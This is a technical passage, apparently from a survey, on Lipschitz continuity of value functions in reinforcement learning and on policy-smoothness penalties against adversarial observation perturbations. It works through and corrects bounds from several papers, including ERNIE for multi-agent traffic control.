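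$$|V(s_0) - V(s_0')| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t L_R L_F^t\, d \;=\; L_R\, d \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma L_F)^t .$$

If $\gamma L_F < 1$, the sum is finite and the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$L_V = \frac{L_R}{1 - \gamma L_F}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the closed-loop constant must be below $1/0.99$, or about 1.01. For $L_R = 1$, the bound is about 2 when $L_F = 0.5$, 100 when $L_F = 1$, and 10,000 when $L_F = 1.01$. The limit on the closed-loop constant is lower for an agent that looks further ahead, falling to about 1.001 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

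The leaning robot shows what can happen beyond the limit. Suppose its loss at each step equals its lean, up to a maximum of 1 point. Without correction, the lean grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so $\gamma L_F$ is 1.188. A perfectly upright robot stays upright and has value 0. A robot that starts with a lean of one millionth reaches a lean of 1 after 76 steps, and its value is about −49. Dividing the starting lean by 1.2 delays the fall by one step and reduces the loss by only about 1%, so the value function has no finite Lipschitz constant around the upright position. With the correction of $0.7s$, a robot that starts with a lean of one millionth loses only two millionths of a point.

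The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if every state gave the same reward, the value function would be constant however erratically the robot moved. The largest stretch in a single step can also be much greater than the average growth over a long run, and the average determines whether small differences keep growing.

The result goes back to Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, who state the condition in terms of the environment and the policy separately. Their constant $L_p$ limits how far the next state moves when the state and the action both change:

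$$\|f(s,a) - f(\hat s,\hat a)\| \le L_p\left(\|s-\hat s\| + \|a - \hat a\|\right).$$

If the policy has constant $L_\pi$, the closed loop has a constant of at most $L_p(1+L_\pi)$. Their Theorem 1 states that if $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi) < 1$, the action-value function $Q^\pi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)},$$

where $L_r$ is the constant of the reward $r(s,a)$. They prove it by lengthening the horizon one step at a time. If the value over $n$ steps has constant $L_n$, the value over $n+1$ steps has a constant of at most $L_r + \gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)L_n$, and these constants converge under the stated condition. The proof also covers random transitions, with Wasserstein distance in place of the distance between next states. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, restate the theorem and note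 that Hinderer had published a similar one for optimal values in 2005.

Splitting the closed loop into two constants makes the condition harder to meet. For the leaning robot, $L_p$ is 1.2 and $L_\pi$ is 0.7, so $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)$ is about 2.02 and the theorem doesn't apply, even though the closed loop halves every lean. The product of constants again leaves out the cancellation between the policy's reaction and the environment's. Rachelson and Lagoudakis acknowledge that only the guarantee is lost when the condition fails, and that estimating $L_Q$ directly is probably better in practice.

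For the optimal value function, $\gamma L_p < 1$ is enough, with no condition on the policy's smoothness. The course notes *Lipschitz MDPs*, last updated in March 2026, derive this from the fact that the maximum of several functions with constant $L$ has a constant of at most $L$. An optimal policy can therefore jump from one action to another while its value changes gradually. The notes apply the result to a shop whose next stock is its current stock plus the order minus a random demand. Two shops that start one unit apart and place the same order stay one unit apart, so $L_p = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a purchase price of 1 per unit, a storage cost of 2 and a shortage cost of 5, the bound on $L_V$ is 60. The true constant is 20, because a shop with a very large surplus pays 2 per step to store one more unit almost indefinitely, and the discounted total approaches $2/(1-0.9)$.

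### Uses of a smooth value function

A Lipschitz value function limits the damage from a dynamics shift. Suppose the real closed loop $F'$ never differs from the training loop $F$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state, and let $V'$ be the value of the same policy under $F'$. The immediate rewards are equal, so

$$V(s) - V'(s) = \gamma\big[V(F(s)) - V(F'(s))\big] + \gamma\big[V(F'(s)) - V'(F'(s))\big].$$

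The first bracket is at most $L_V\varepsilon$ in size. The second is at most $D$, the largest difference between $V$ and $V'$ in any state. Hence $D \le \gamma L_V\varepsilon + \gamma D$, which gives

$$D \le \frac{\gamma L_V\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the corrected leaning robot with a reward of $-|s|$, $L_V$ is 1.98. If a steady wind adds 0.01 to the lean at every step, the bound is 1.96. The actual loss for a robot that starts upright is also 1.96, so here the bound is exact. The bound doesn't help with the load that turned 1.2 into 1.8, because that load changes the next lean by $0.6|s|$, and no single $\varepsilon$ covers every possible lean.

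Rachelson and Lagoudakis instead used the result to reduce the number of states a learning algorithm has to examine. If the best action in a state beats the second best by $\Delta$, the gap can shrink by at most $2L_Q$ per unit of distance, so the same action remains best within a ball of radius $\Delta/(2L_Q)$ around that state. The algorithm can then skip the other states in the ball. They tested this on a pendulum balanced on a cart, with a choice of three actions every 0.1 seconds. The algorithm produced five policies, each consisting of 8,000 such balls, and all five could balance the pendulum indefinitely from random states near the upright position.

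Rachelson and Lagoudakis's pendulum doesn't satisfy the theorem at ordinary discount factors. With the masses and lengths they give, a small lean with a matching outward speed grows by a factor of about 1.52 per step if the cart isn't pushed. So $L_p$ is at least 1.52, and $\gamma L_p < 1$ requires a discount factor below 0.66, at which a reward half a second away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one. The experiment worked because they assumed a fixed, pessimistic radius constant instead of computing one from the theorem.

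Pirotta and colleagues use smoothness to choose how far to move the policy's weights in each update. Under further assumptions about the policy, they show that the gradient of the expected reward is Lipschitz in the weights. This lets them choose a step size that guarantees an improvement, and smaller Lipschitz constants allow larger steps. More recently, Chen and colleagues cited both papers to justify their smooth critic.

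### A bound without the condition

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, study teams of agents, such as the traffic lights of neighbouring junctions. They call an environment smooth if

$$|r(s,a)-r(s',a)| \le L_r\|s-s'\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s',a)\|_1 \le L_P\|s-s'\|.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences in probability, so it is twice the total variation distance and never exceeds 2. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Their Theorem 3.1 states that for every policy, however erratic,

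$$|Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s',a)| \le \left(L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\right)\|s-s'\|.$$

If the policy's action probabilities are also Lipschitz, with constant $L_\pi$ in the same norm, then $V^\pi$ is Lipschitz too, with $L_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ added to the constant. This does not require $\gamma L_P < 1$.

The proof uses only a one-step lookahead. The immediate rewards differ by at most $L_r\|s-s'\|$. Values are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so changing the next-state distribution by $L_P\|s-s'\|$ changes the expected future value by at most $L_P\|s-s'\|/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting this by one step gives the second term.

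An unstable robot needs no special treatment under total variation distance. If two next-state distributions have a total variation distance of 0.1, we can pair their random outcomes so that both copies of the robot land in exactly the same state with probability 0.9. The copies then have the same future, so it doesn't matter whether the loop would have magnified a difference between them. In the remaining cases, the bound assumes the largest possible difference in value. Under Wasserstein distance, two copies can be close without ever coinciding, so the proof has to track the distance between them through all later steps, and this requires the condition on $\gamma L_F$.

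### A smooth policy that is nearly optimal

An optimal policy normally picks the action with the highest optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change of state can switch the choice from one to the other. Bukharin and colleagues replace this hard choice with the softmax, which gives each action a probability that rises with its value:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\eta Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

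Suppose two actions have values 1.0 and 0.9. The better one has probability 0.73 with $\eta = 10$ and 0.99995 with $\eta = 100$. As the state changes and the values cross, the probabilities pass gradually through one half. Increasing $\eta$ reduces the lost reward but makes this change steeper.

Their Theorem 3.2 puts numbers on this trade-off for a finite set of $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. In a smooth environment, for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a policy that loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal value in any state and whose action probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most

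$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|\;L_Q}{\epsilon},$$

where $L_Q$ is the constant from Theorem 3.1. The softmax with $\eta = \log|\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon$ is such a policy. Theorem 3.1 holds for all policies, including the optimal one, so $Q^*$ is Lipschitz, and the softmax of gradually changing values changes gradually.

The printed proof has a gap. Bukharin and colleagues claim that with this $\eta$, the actions that fall short of the best by $\epsilon$ or more have a total probability of at most $\epsilon$, but their inequality only shows that it is at most 1. A standard property of the softmax repairs the proof. The average of $Q^*$ under $\pi_\eta$ is below the maximum by at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\eta$, which equals $\epsilon$. Over the discounted future, this adds up to a loss of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than the theorem allows, so the theorem is true.

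The policy is smooth only in its probabilities. When two actions are nearly tied, the robot picks each with roughly equal probability at every step, so it can still jump from a full push forward to a full push back.

### Deterministic dynamics under total variation

Even an environment in which nothing moves has no finite Lipschitz constant under total variation, because two different deterministic outcomes are always the maximum distance apart, which is 2 in the norm that Bukharin and colleagues use. Deterministic dynamics satisfy their definition only if any two sufficiently close states lead to exactly the same next state. On a continuous state space without gaps, all states must then have the same next state under a given action.

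Pirotta and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that deterministic transitions can be Lipschitz under Wasserstein distance but never under total variation, so they chose Wasserstein distance. Saleh and colleagues also chose it, so that they could compare deterministic policies, which have the same problem under total variation.

This rules out the examples that Bukharin and colleagues give. They write that environments governed by physical laws are often smooth, and name MuJoCo and Pendulum, a standard simulated task. Pendulum computes the next angle and speed from equations of motion without a random term, and MuJoCo's physics is also deterministic, so both fail the definition even where the motion is gentle. The paper also describes Lunar Lander as smooth except where the craft lands or crashes, but a lander coasting with its engines off follows a deterministic path, so it fails the definition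 in mid-air too.

One of their remarks seems to offer a way out, since it states that the results hold for any discrete state and action space, and the proofs do add up probabilities over separate states. On a finite grid with spacing $h$, different states are at least $h$ apart, so every environment satisfies the transition condition with $L_P = 2/h$. Theorem 3.1 then applies to a pendulum whose states have been rounded to the grid. For neighbouring cells with different successors and $\gamma = 0.99$, it limits the difference in action value to

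$$L_r h + \frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.01} = L_r h + 198.$$

All values lie between −100 and 100, so they can't differ by more than 200 anyway. Rounding the states makes the theorem applicable, but its bound of 198 is barely below that limit, and a finer grid doesn't change it.

Enough random noise makes the bound in Theorem 3.1 informative. Suppose the uncorrected leaning robot, with its factor of 1.2, also receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step. The next-state distributions now overlap, and $L_P$ is about 9.6. With the penalty capped at 1 per step, Theorem 3.1 gives a constant of about 950. Values in this task range over 100 points, so the bound is informative for leans less than about 0.1 apart, roughly the size of the noise. With noise of 0.001, the constant rises to about 95,000. The bound on the softmax policy is weaker still. Suppose the noisier robot can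 only push forward or back by a fixed amount. If Theorem 3.2 is used to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, the policy's Lipschitz constant can be as high as about 263,000, which would allow the policy to switch completely from one push to the other within a lean of 0.000008.

The two results cover different robots. The corrected robot without noise satisfies the Wasserstein condition but not the total variation one. Adding noise to the uncorrected robot satisfies the total variation condition, but its loop expands too fast for the Wasserstein theorem to apply. Only the Wasserstein version is relevant to a walking robot in a deterministic simulator, and its condition is hard to meet.

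### Partly smooth and non-smooth environments

Rachelson and Lagoudakis suggest using local Lipschitz constants for dynamics with jumps. If there are only a few possible actions, the policy is constant over large regions, so the policy's local constant there is zero and their condition reduces to $\gamma L_p < 1$. They don't prove this version separately, and it needs care for a fixed policy because two runs that start in a region where the policy is constant can later end up on opposite sides of a switch between actions and then separate abruptly.

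Bukharin and colleagues argue that many environments are non-smooth only in a small fraction of their states. They expect the optimal policy to be locally smooth in most states, so that a preference for smooth policies does little harm. They give no theorem for this, and an agent may visit that small fraction of states often. A walking robot's feet, for example, touch the ground at every stride. A jump also affects the values of earlier states. Suppose a lander coasts towards the edge of its pad, earning 1 if it lands on the pad and −1 if it misses. Two such landers a millimetre apart can differ in value by 0.73 even 100 steps before touchdown. If they can steer, the difference may disappear, because both have time to move towards the middle of the pad. By contrast, *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2023) reports that action values fail to be Lipschitz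 in many typical domains, and proposes a looser definition of smoothness for them.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that when the environment is not smooth at all, the optimal policy may not be smooth either, but they argue that non-smooth policies are typically not robust. A smooth policy might therefore earn less reward under the training conditions but more under altered ones. This argument is also informal, and it can fail. For example, a robot heading for a pillar should pass it on the left or the right, but a policy that changes its steering angle continuously from one to the other must steer straight at the pillar in some state.

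The paper presents its experiments as support for smoothness as a useful assumption, but they compare policies trained with and without a smoothness penalty and don't measure how smooth the environments are. The penalty could help even in a rough environment, because the paper's Theorem 3.3, on false observations, assumes that the policy is smooth but not that the dynamics are.

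## Penalising the policy's sensitivity to its input

Training can directly adjust the policy but not the environment's dynamics, so the most common substitute for smooth dynamics is a smooth policy. A penalty added to the training objective grows when nearby observations lead to very different actions. The penalty depends only on the policy network, so it works with any black-box environment. Its guarantees apply when the policy receives false observations. Researchers have also had some success using it against changed dynamics, but the theory doesn't explain why it should help there.

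### Searching for the worst nearby observation

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, measure a policy's sensitivity as the largest change in its output when the observation moves by at most $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the policy visits:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(s),\,\pi_\theta(s+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

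For a deterministic policy, $D$ is the squared distance between the two actions. For a stochastic policy, it is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, this divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means divided by $\sigma^2$.

Each round of training has four steps:

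1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. At each recorded state, add a small random error $\delta$ to the observation.
3. Compute how $D$ changes with $\delta$ and move $\delta$ in the direction that increases $D$. If $\delta$ is now larger than $\epsilon$, bring it back to the nearest allowed value. Shen and colleagues repeat this step ten times.
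4. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update the policy's weights to raise the expected reward and lower $\lambda D$.

The third step is projected gradient descent (strictly, ascent, since it looks for a maximum). Only the first step runs the environment, and the penalty's derivatives are all taken through the policy network.

Suppose the leaning robot, with $f(s,a) = 1.2s + a$, chooses its action at random, centred on $-0.7s$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving out a constant factor, $D$ is $(0.7\delta)^2/0.1^2 = 49\delta^2$, and its derivative with respect to $\delta$ is $98\delta$. Shen and colleagues use a step size of $0.2\epsilon$, which is 0.01 when $\epsilon$ is 0.05. A search that starts at 0.01 then moves to 0.020, 0.039 and 0.078, and the projection reduces the last value to 0.05. With $\delta$ fixed there, the derivative of $D$ with respect to the correction strength, currently 0.7,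 is 0.35, so the penalty favours a weaker correction. This calculation does not use the environment's factor of 1.2.

The search has to start from a random error because at $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical and $D$ is at its minimum, so its derivative is zero and the search would never move. A random error may also land beyond a nearby jump in the policy's output, so the penalty can detect jumps that a gradient penalty would miss.

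Shen and colleagues mainly wanted agents to learn from less data. They argued that environments with smooth transitions favour smooth policies, so a smoothness penalty narrows the search for a good one. They added the penalty to DDPG and to TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and trained ten policies per task for 500,000 steps each. With TRPO, the penalty raised the mean reward on all four simulated robots (Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant). On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, penalised policies also lost reward more slowly as random or deliberately chosen errors in the observations grew.

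### Certified bounds and stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues arrived at a very similar penalty in the same year, starting from robustness. They show that false observations can reduce a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between its action distributions at nearby observations. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which gives an upper bound on that distance and is easier to compute. For deterministic policies, where total variation is not useful, the penalty uses the ordinary distance between the actions. For an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty applies when a nearby observation would change which action that is.

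A gradient search can miss the worst observation and make the policy look smoother than it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore also try certified output bounds, which can make the policy look less smooth than it is. The software computes these bounds by passing a whole range of observations through the network at once. Suppose a reading of 0.5 may be off by 0.1, and a ReLU unit doubles the reading, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The reading lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the result before the replacement lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the output is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 0.2 for every allowed error.

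Such ranges can be too wide. If a network subtracts a reading from itself, the result is always zero, but treating the two copies as separate ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. Convex relaxation, which Zhang and colleagues use, bounds each unit's response above and below by simpler functions and can keep track of some of these dependencies. It takes only a constant factor more computation than evaluating the network once. Training then lowers the upper bound on the change in action, and the true worst case cannot exceed that bound.

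The experiments tested the penalty with PPO, a standard algorithm for training stochastic policies, on three simulated robots. Each attack could change every rescaled sensor reading by up to 0.075, or 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d. The table gives average rewards for the version of the penalty that searches by noisy gradient steps. The rewards under attack are the lowest across five attacks.

| Robot | Plain PPO, no attack | Plain PPO, attacked | Penalised PPO, no attack | Penalised PPO, attacked |
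|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalised humanoid lost 8% of its reward under attack, while the unpenalised one lost 83%. Certified bounds gave lower rewards under attack than the noisy search on all three robots, although with DDPG the bounds did better on some tasks. Training on attacked observations without the penalty worked badly. A humanoid trained that way at every step earned a reward of 141 even without an attack.

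The attacks also revealed a weakness of the penalty. It treats all changes of action alike, but the false reading that changes the action most is not always the most harmful. One attack, like the penalty, searches for the reading that changes the action most. Another, Robust Sarsa, first learns how valuable each action is for the trained policy and then searches for the reading that leads to the least valuable action. On the plain Hopper, the first attack reduced the reward to 1,505 and Robust Sarsa reduced it to 779. On the penalised Hopper, they reduced it to 2,997 and 1,403.

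In Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 reduced a plain agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. An agent trained with the penalty and a gradient search still scored 21 under attack. But the certified bounds could not guarantee that any of its actions would stay the same under attack, so a different attack might still have succeeded.

The penalty does not give the best policy against false observations. Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no policy that is best in every state, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one. In their three-state example, an adversary who changes what the agent sees reduces the reward of the policy that is optimal without an adversary to zero, while a policy that acts at random regardless of what it sees still earns some reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal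 Adversary* notes that the 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the adversarial problem. This follow-up alternates between training the adversary and training the policy, keeping the other fixed each time.

### Teams of agents and the Stackelberg version

Bukharin and colleagues extend the penalty to teams of agents, in a method called ERNIE. Each agent $k$ has its own policy and its own observation $o_k$, and training minimises

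$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\,\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative expected reward. The penalty made the agents more robust, but training became unstable. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the search amplifies a problem that teams already have, because all the agents change their policies at the same time.

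Their remedy treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the search for $\delta$ is the follower. An ordinary update treats the error found by the search as a fixed number. The Stackelberg update takes into account that the search would have found a different error if the weights had been different. If $\delta^K(\theta)$ is the error after $K$ search steps, the gradient of the penalty is

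$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}.$$

For example, let the policy be $-ks$ with $k = 1$, and let $D = k^2\delta^2$. One gradient ascent step on $\delta$ with step size 0.5 moves it from 0.1 to 0.2. At that point, the ordinary gradient with respect to $k$ is $2k\delta^2 = 0.08$. The Stackelberg gradient also includes the effect of $k$ on the search step. A larger $k$ would have increased $\delta$ more, which adds another 0.08, so the gradient that lowers $k$ is twice as large.

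The extra term matters only because the search stops early. If the errors in this example were limited to 0.15, the search would end at 0.15 for every $k$ near 1, and the extra term would be zero. More generally, the term vanishes whenever the search has reached a smooth, isolated maximum. The Stackelberg version is therefore best seen as a correction for a short search, and it should matter less as the search gets longer.

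ERNIE's penalty adds a moderate amount of computing time. In a navigation task with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds without the penalty and 1.83 seconds with it. M3DDPG, which instead trains each agent against the worst actions of the others, took 3.25 seconds.

Bukharin and colleagues also adapt the penalty to handle misbehaving teammates. They find the single agent whose change of action would most alter the team's estimated value, and penalise how much that value changes. For very large teams, they describe the other agents by a distribution of states and search over shifts of that distribution within a limited Wasserstein distance.

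### What a smooth policy guarantees

Bukharin and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 shows how policy smoothness limits the damage from false observations. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the policy's action probabilities have Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_1$, and no observation is off by more than $\epsilon$. If $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on the false observations, then

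$$|V^\pi(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2L_\pi\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The errors may differ from step to step, and an adversary may choose them. Unlike Theorems 3.1 and 3.2, which require smooth dynamics, this theorem makes no assumption about how the environment responds.

The proof follows the error through time. At any state, a false observation changes the action probabilities by at most $L_\pi\epsilon$ in total. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whether or not the observation was false, so the next-state probabilities also change by at most $L_\pi\epsilon$. After $t$ steps, the difference is at most $tL_\pi\epsilon$. No reward exceeds 1 in size, so visiting different states costs at most

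$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, t\,L_\pi\epsilon = \frac{\gamma L_\pi\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and choosing different actions in those states costs at most $L_\pi\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ more. These add up to exactly $L_\pi\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the theorem's factor of 2 is unnecessary.

Even so, the bound is very weak. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_\pi\epsilon = 0.01$, which means that false observations change the chosen action at most once in 200 steps on average. The theorem then permits a loss of

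$$\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.01^2} = 200.$$

This is the largest loss possible with these rewards, so the theorem rules out nothing. Without the unnecessary factor, the bound is 100. The published bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 point only if false observations change at most one action in 40,000.

That is a strict requirement for the leaning robot. With a correction of $0.7s$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 in its actions, $L_\pi$ is about 5.6, so its lean sensor would have to be accurate to about 0.00001. Yet a constant sensor error of 0.1, more than ten thousand times as large, makes the robot lean backwards by only 0.14 on average.

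The bound has to be weak because it covers every possible environment, including those where a single mistake is fatal. For example, suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 point per step until its first wrong action, and loses 1 point per step from that action onwards. If false observations cause a wrong action with probability 0.005 per step, its value falls from 100 to about 33. Any bound that holds for all dynamics must allow for this loss of 67, so removing the factor of 2 already brings the bound fairly close to the best possible for these numbers.

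Theorem 3.3 also excludes deterministic policies that vary with a continuous observation because, like most deterministic dynamics, they have no finite Lipschitz constant in the norm $\|\cdot\|_1$. It therefore does not cover two of the algorithms that Bukharin and colleagues combine with ERNIE. MADDPG trains deterministic policies, and QCOMBO always picks the action with the highest estimated value. The penalty may still help both algorithms.

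The theorem also doesn't cover a shift in dynamics. Bukharin and colleagues leave changes in the transition dynamics to future work, and Zhang and colleagues consider the robust Markov decision process more suitable than their own framework for changes in mass or length. The ERNIE paper still claims robustness to changing dynamics. Its informal argument is that altered dynamics lead agents into unfamiliar situations, and that training on perturbed observations covers some of these if the change is small.

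This is plausible for mild changes, but a smoother policy can also be less robust. The load makes the leaning robot fall when its correction is $0.7s$, but a stronger and less smooth correction of $1.2s$ would shrink the lean by 40% per step under the same load.

### Traffic lights and particle games

In the main experiments with ERNIE, four agents control the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. The roads are 400 metres long, and 700 cars an hour enter through each incoming lane. Each agent sets its lights every second. Its reward falls with queues, waiting time, delays, emergency stops and light changes, and rises with the number of cars that get through. Bukharin and colleagues trained the agents under these conditions and then changed the speed of the cars, the traffic flows, the road network or the accuracy of the observations. The first three changes are dynamics shifts,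 which the theorem does not cover.

The table shows the average rewards with COMA, an algorithm that trains stochastic policies for teams. Rewards closer to zero are better. Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained agents to control the larger grids.

| Test conditions | COMA alone | ERNIE without Stackelberg | Full ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | −94.0 | −83.1 | −78.4 |
| Observation noise 0.1 | −108.1 | −84.7 | −86.4 |
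| Observation noise 1.0 | −113.2 | −101.4 | −102.5 |
| Car speed 30 m/s | −108.5 | −91.7 | −91.7 |
| Four-by-four grid | −384.2 | −369.4 | −394.1 |
| Six-by-six grid | −330.6 | −319.2 | −337.3 |

Full ERNIE leads COMA by about 16 points under the training conditions. The lead grows to 22 with light noise, stays at about 17 when the cars go faster, and shrinks to 11 with heavy noise. Most of the advantage in the changed environments was therefore already present under the training conditions, and better training may explain it as well as robustness does. Heavy noise also lowers full ERNIE's result more than COMA's, by 24 points against 19.

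On the larger grids, full ERNIE does slightly worse than COMA alone, although the paper describes ERNIE as outperforming the baselines there. The claim holds for QCOMBO, where ERNIE improves the reward from −402 to −217 on the four-by-four grid and from −321 to −153 on the six-by-six grid. These are the strongest results for a dynamics shift, but the theorem doesn't cover QCOMBO.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained each method from ten random starting points and tested the resulting policies with altered car speeds and with noisy observations. The best runs were equally good for all methods, and ERNIE mainly improved the bad ones. When random Gaussian errors replaced the search, the agents coped well with Gaussian noise in their observations but poorly with a change in car speed. Policies with 128 or 256 hidden units held up better than those with 32 or 64 as test conditions moved further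 from those in training.

The particle games are simple simulations in which agents move as points on a plane. The four tasks were cooperative navigation, predator and prey, tag, and cooperative communication. These tests only added noise of different strengths to the cooperating agents' observations. ERNIE matched or beat plain MADDPG throughout, and the full version matched or beat the one without the Stackelberg term. M3DDPG also gave some protection against noisy observations, which surprised Bukharin and colleagues because it is designed to guard against harmful actions by other agents.

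### Three penalties and a learned weight

Two later methods address the weakness that Robust Sarsa exposed by considering how harmful a change of action is. Radial applies the ordinary training loss to a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives good actions the lowest probability that the certified bounds allow and bad actions the highest. WocaR-RL favours actions that keep a high value even if an adversary falsifies all later observations. In practice, both work better when combined with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tries to explain why.

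They bound the same quantity for all three methods, the gap $G$ between a policy's expected reward with true observations and with the worst false ones. For the original penalty the bound is

$$G \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size and $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is the largest total variation distance that a false observation can cause in state $s$. The 2020 paper had the constant as $2R_{\max}\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$, because its derivation left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first term. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, so it hardly matters in practice. Once converted to the norm $\|\cdot\|_1$, the corrected bound matches Theorem 3.3 without the factor of 2.

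More usefully, the bound now averages over the states the policy visits, as training does, whereas the original bound used the worst case over all states. A single sensitive state that the policy rarely reaches therefore no longer makes the bound large.

The bound for Radial adds a term for harm:

$$G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{TV}(s)\big].$$

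Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst attack, $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The first term, Radial's loss, measures the direct harm of the changed actions in the states that the policy normally visits. The second term, Zhang and colleagues' penalty, accounts for the different states that the changed actions lead to, so there is good reason to use both.

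The bound for WocaR-RL is less informative. Its first term contains the policy's average advantage over its attacked version, and equals $-G$ by a standard identity that the paper uses in another proof. The bound is therefore $G \le -G + 2B$, where $B$ is the right-hand side of the first bound, and solving for $G$ gives the first bound again. Lowering the first term as written would widen the gap. A separate theorem justifies WocaR-RL better, since it gives a lower bound, containing both the WocaR-RL term and the penalty, on how much an update improves the reward under attack.

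Andam and colleagues then turn to the penalty weight $\lambda$, which researchers usually choose by trying several values and keep fixed. They instead set a tolerance, for example that an attack may cost at most 20% of the current reward, and treat it as a constraint. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating the constraint that training adjusts along with the policy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\big),$$

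where $C$ is the estimated bound on the gap, $\Delta$ is the largest gap allowed and $\nu$ is a step size. If the current reward is 4,000, $\Delta$ is 800. An estimate of 1,000 raises the weight, and an estimate of 600 lowers it.

Because the bounds are loose, the constraint can be much stricter than it sounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and a total reward of 100, a 20% tolerance requires an average total variation distance of at most 0.001. Andam and colleagues soften the constraint in practice by estimating the largest reward from recorded data, rescaling the penalty's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient, and capping $\lambda$ at a value between 0.05 and 1 chosen by grid search. If the estimate never falls below the tolerance, $\lambda$ rises to the cap and stays there, so the method again uses a fixed weight.

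Testing such defences requires attackers that adapt to them. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that researchers have developed adaptive attacks against penalties of this kind. They recommend certificates, which give a provable lower bound on a trained policy's performance under any allowed error but require adding random noise to its observations. Andam and colleagues instead rely on a much larger number of attackers. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers, using Robust Sarsa and two methods that train the attacker by reinforcement learning, and gave each 1,000 episodes. The whole evaluation took about 33,000 processor-hours.

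The table gives each method's lowest reward across the three kinds of attack, with its reward under true observations in brackets.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty, fixed weight | 3,796 (4,903) | 1,129 (3,555) | 401 (6,129) |
| Original penalty, learned weight | 4,802 (4,983) | 1,074 (2,276) | 3,866 (5,763) |
| Radial | 4,028 (4,054) | 859 (3,487) | 543 (3,114) |
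| Radial and original penalty, fixed weight | 4,614 (5,272) | 1,054 (2,877) | 3,977 (4,588) |
| Radial bound, learned weight | 3,728 (5,903) | 1,487 (2,617) | 4,644 (5,585) |
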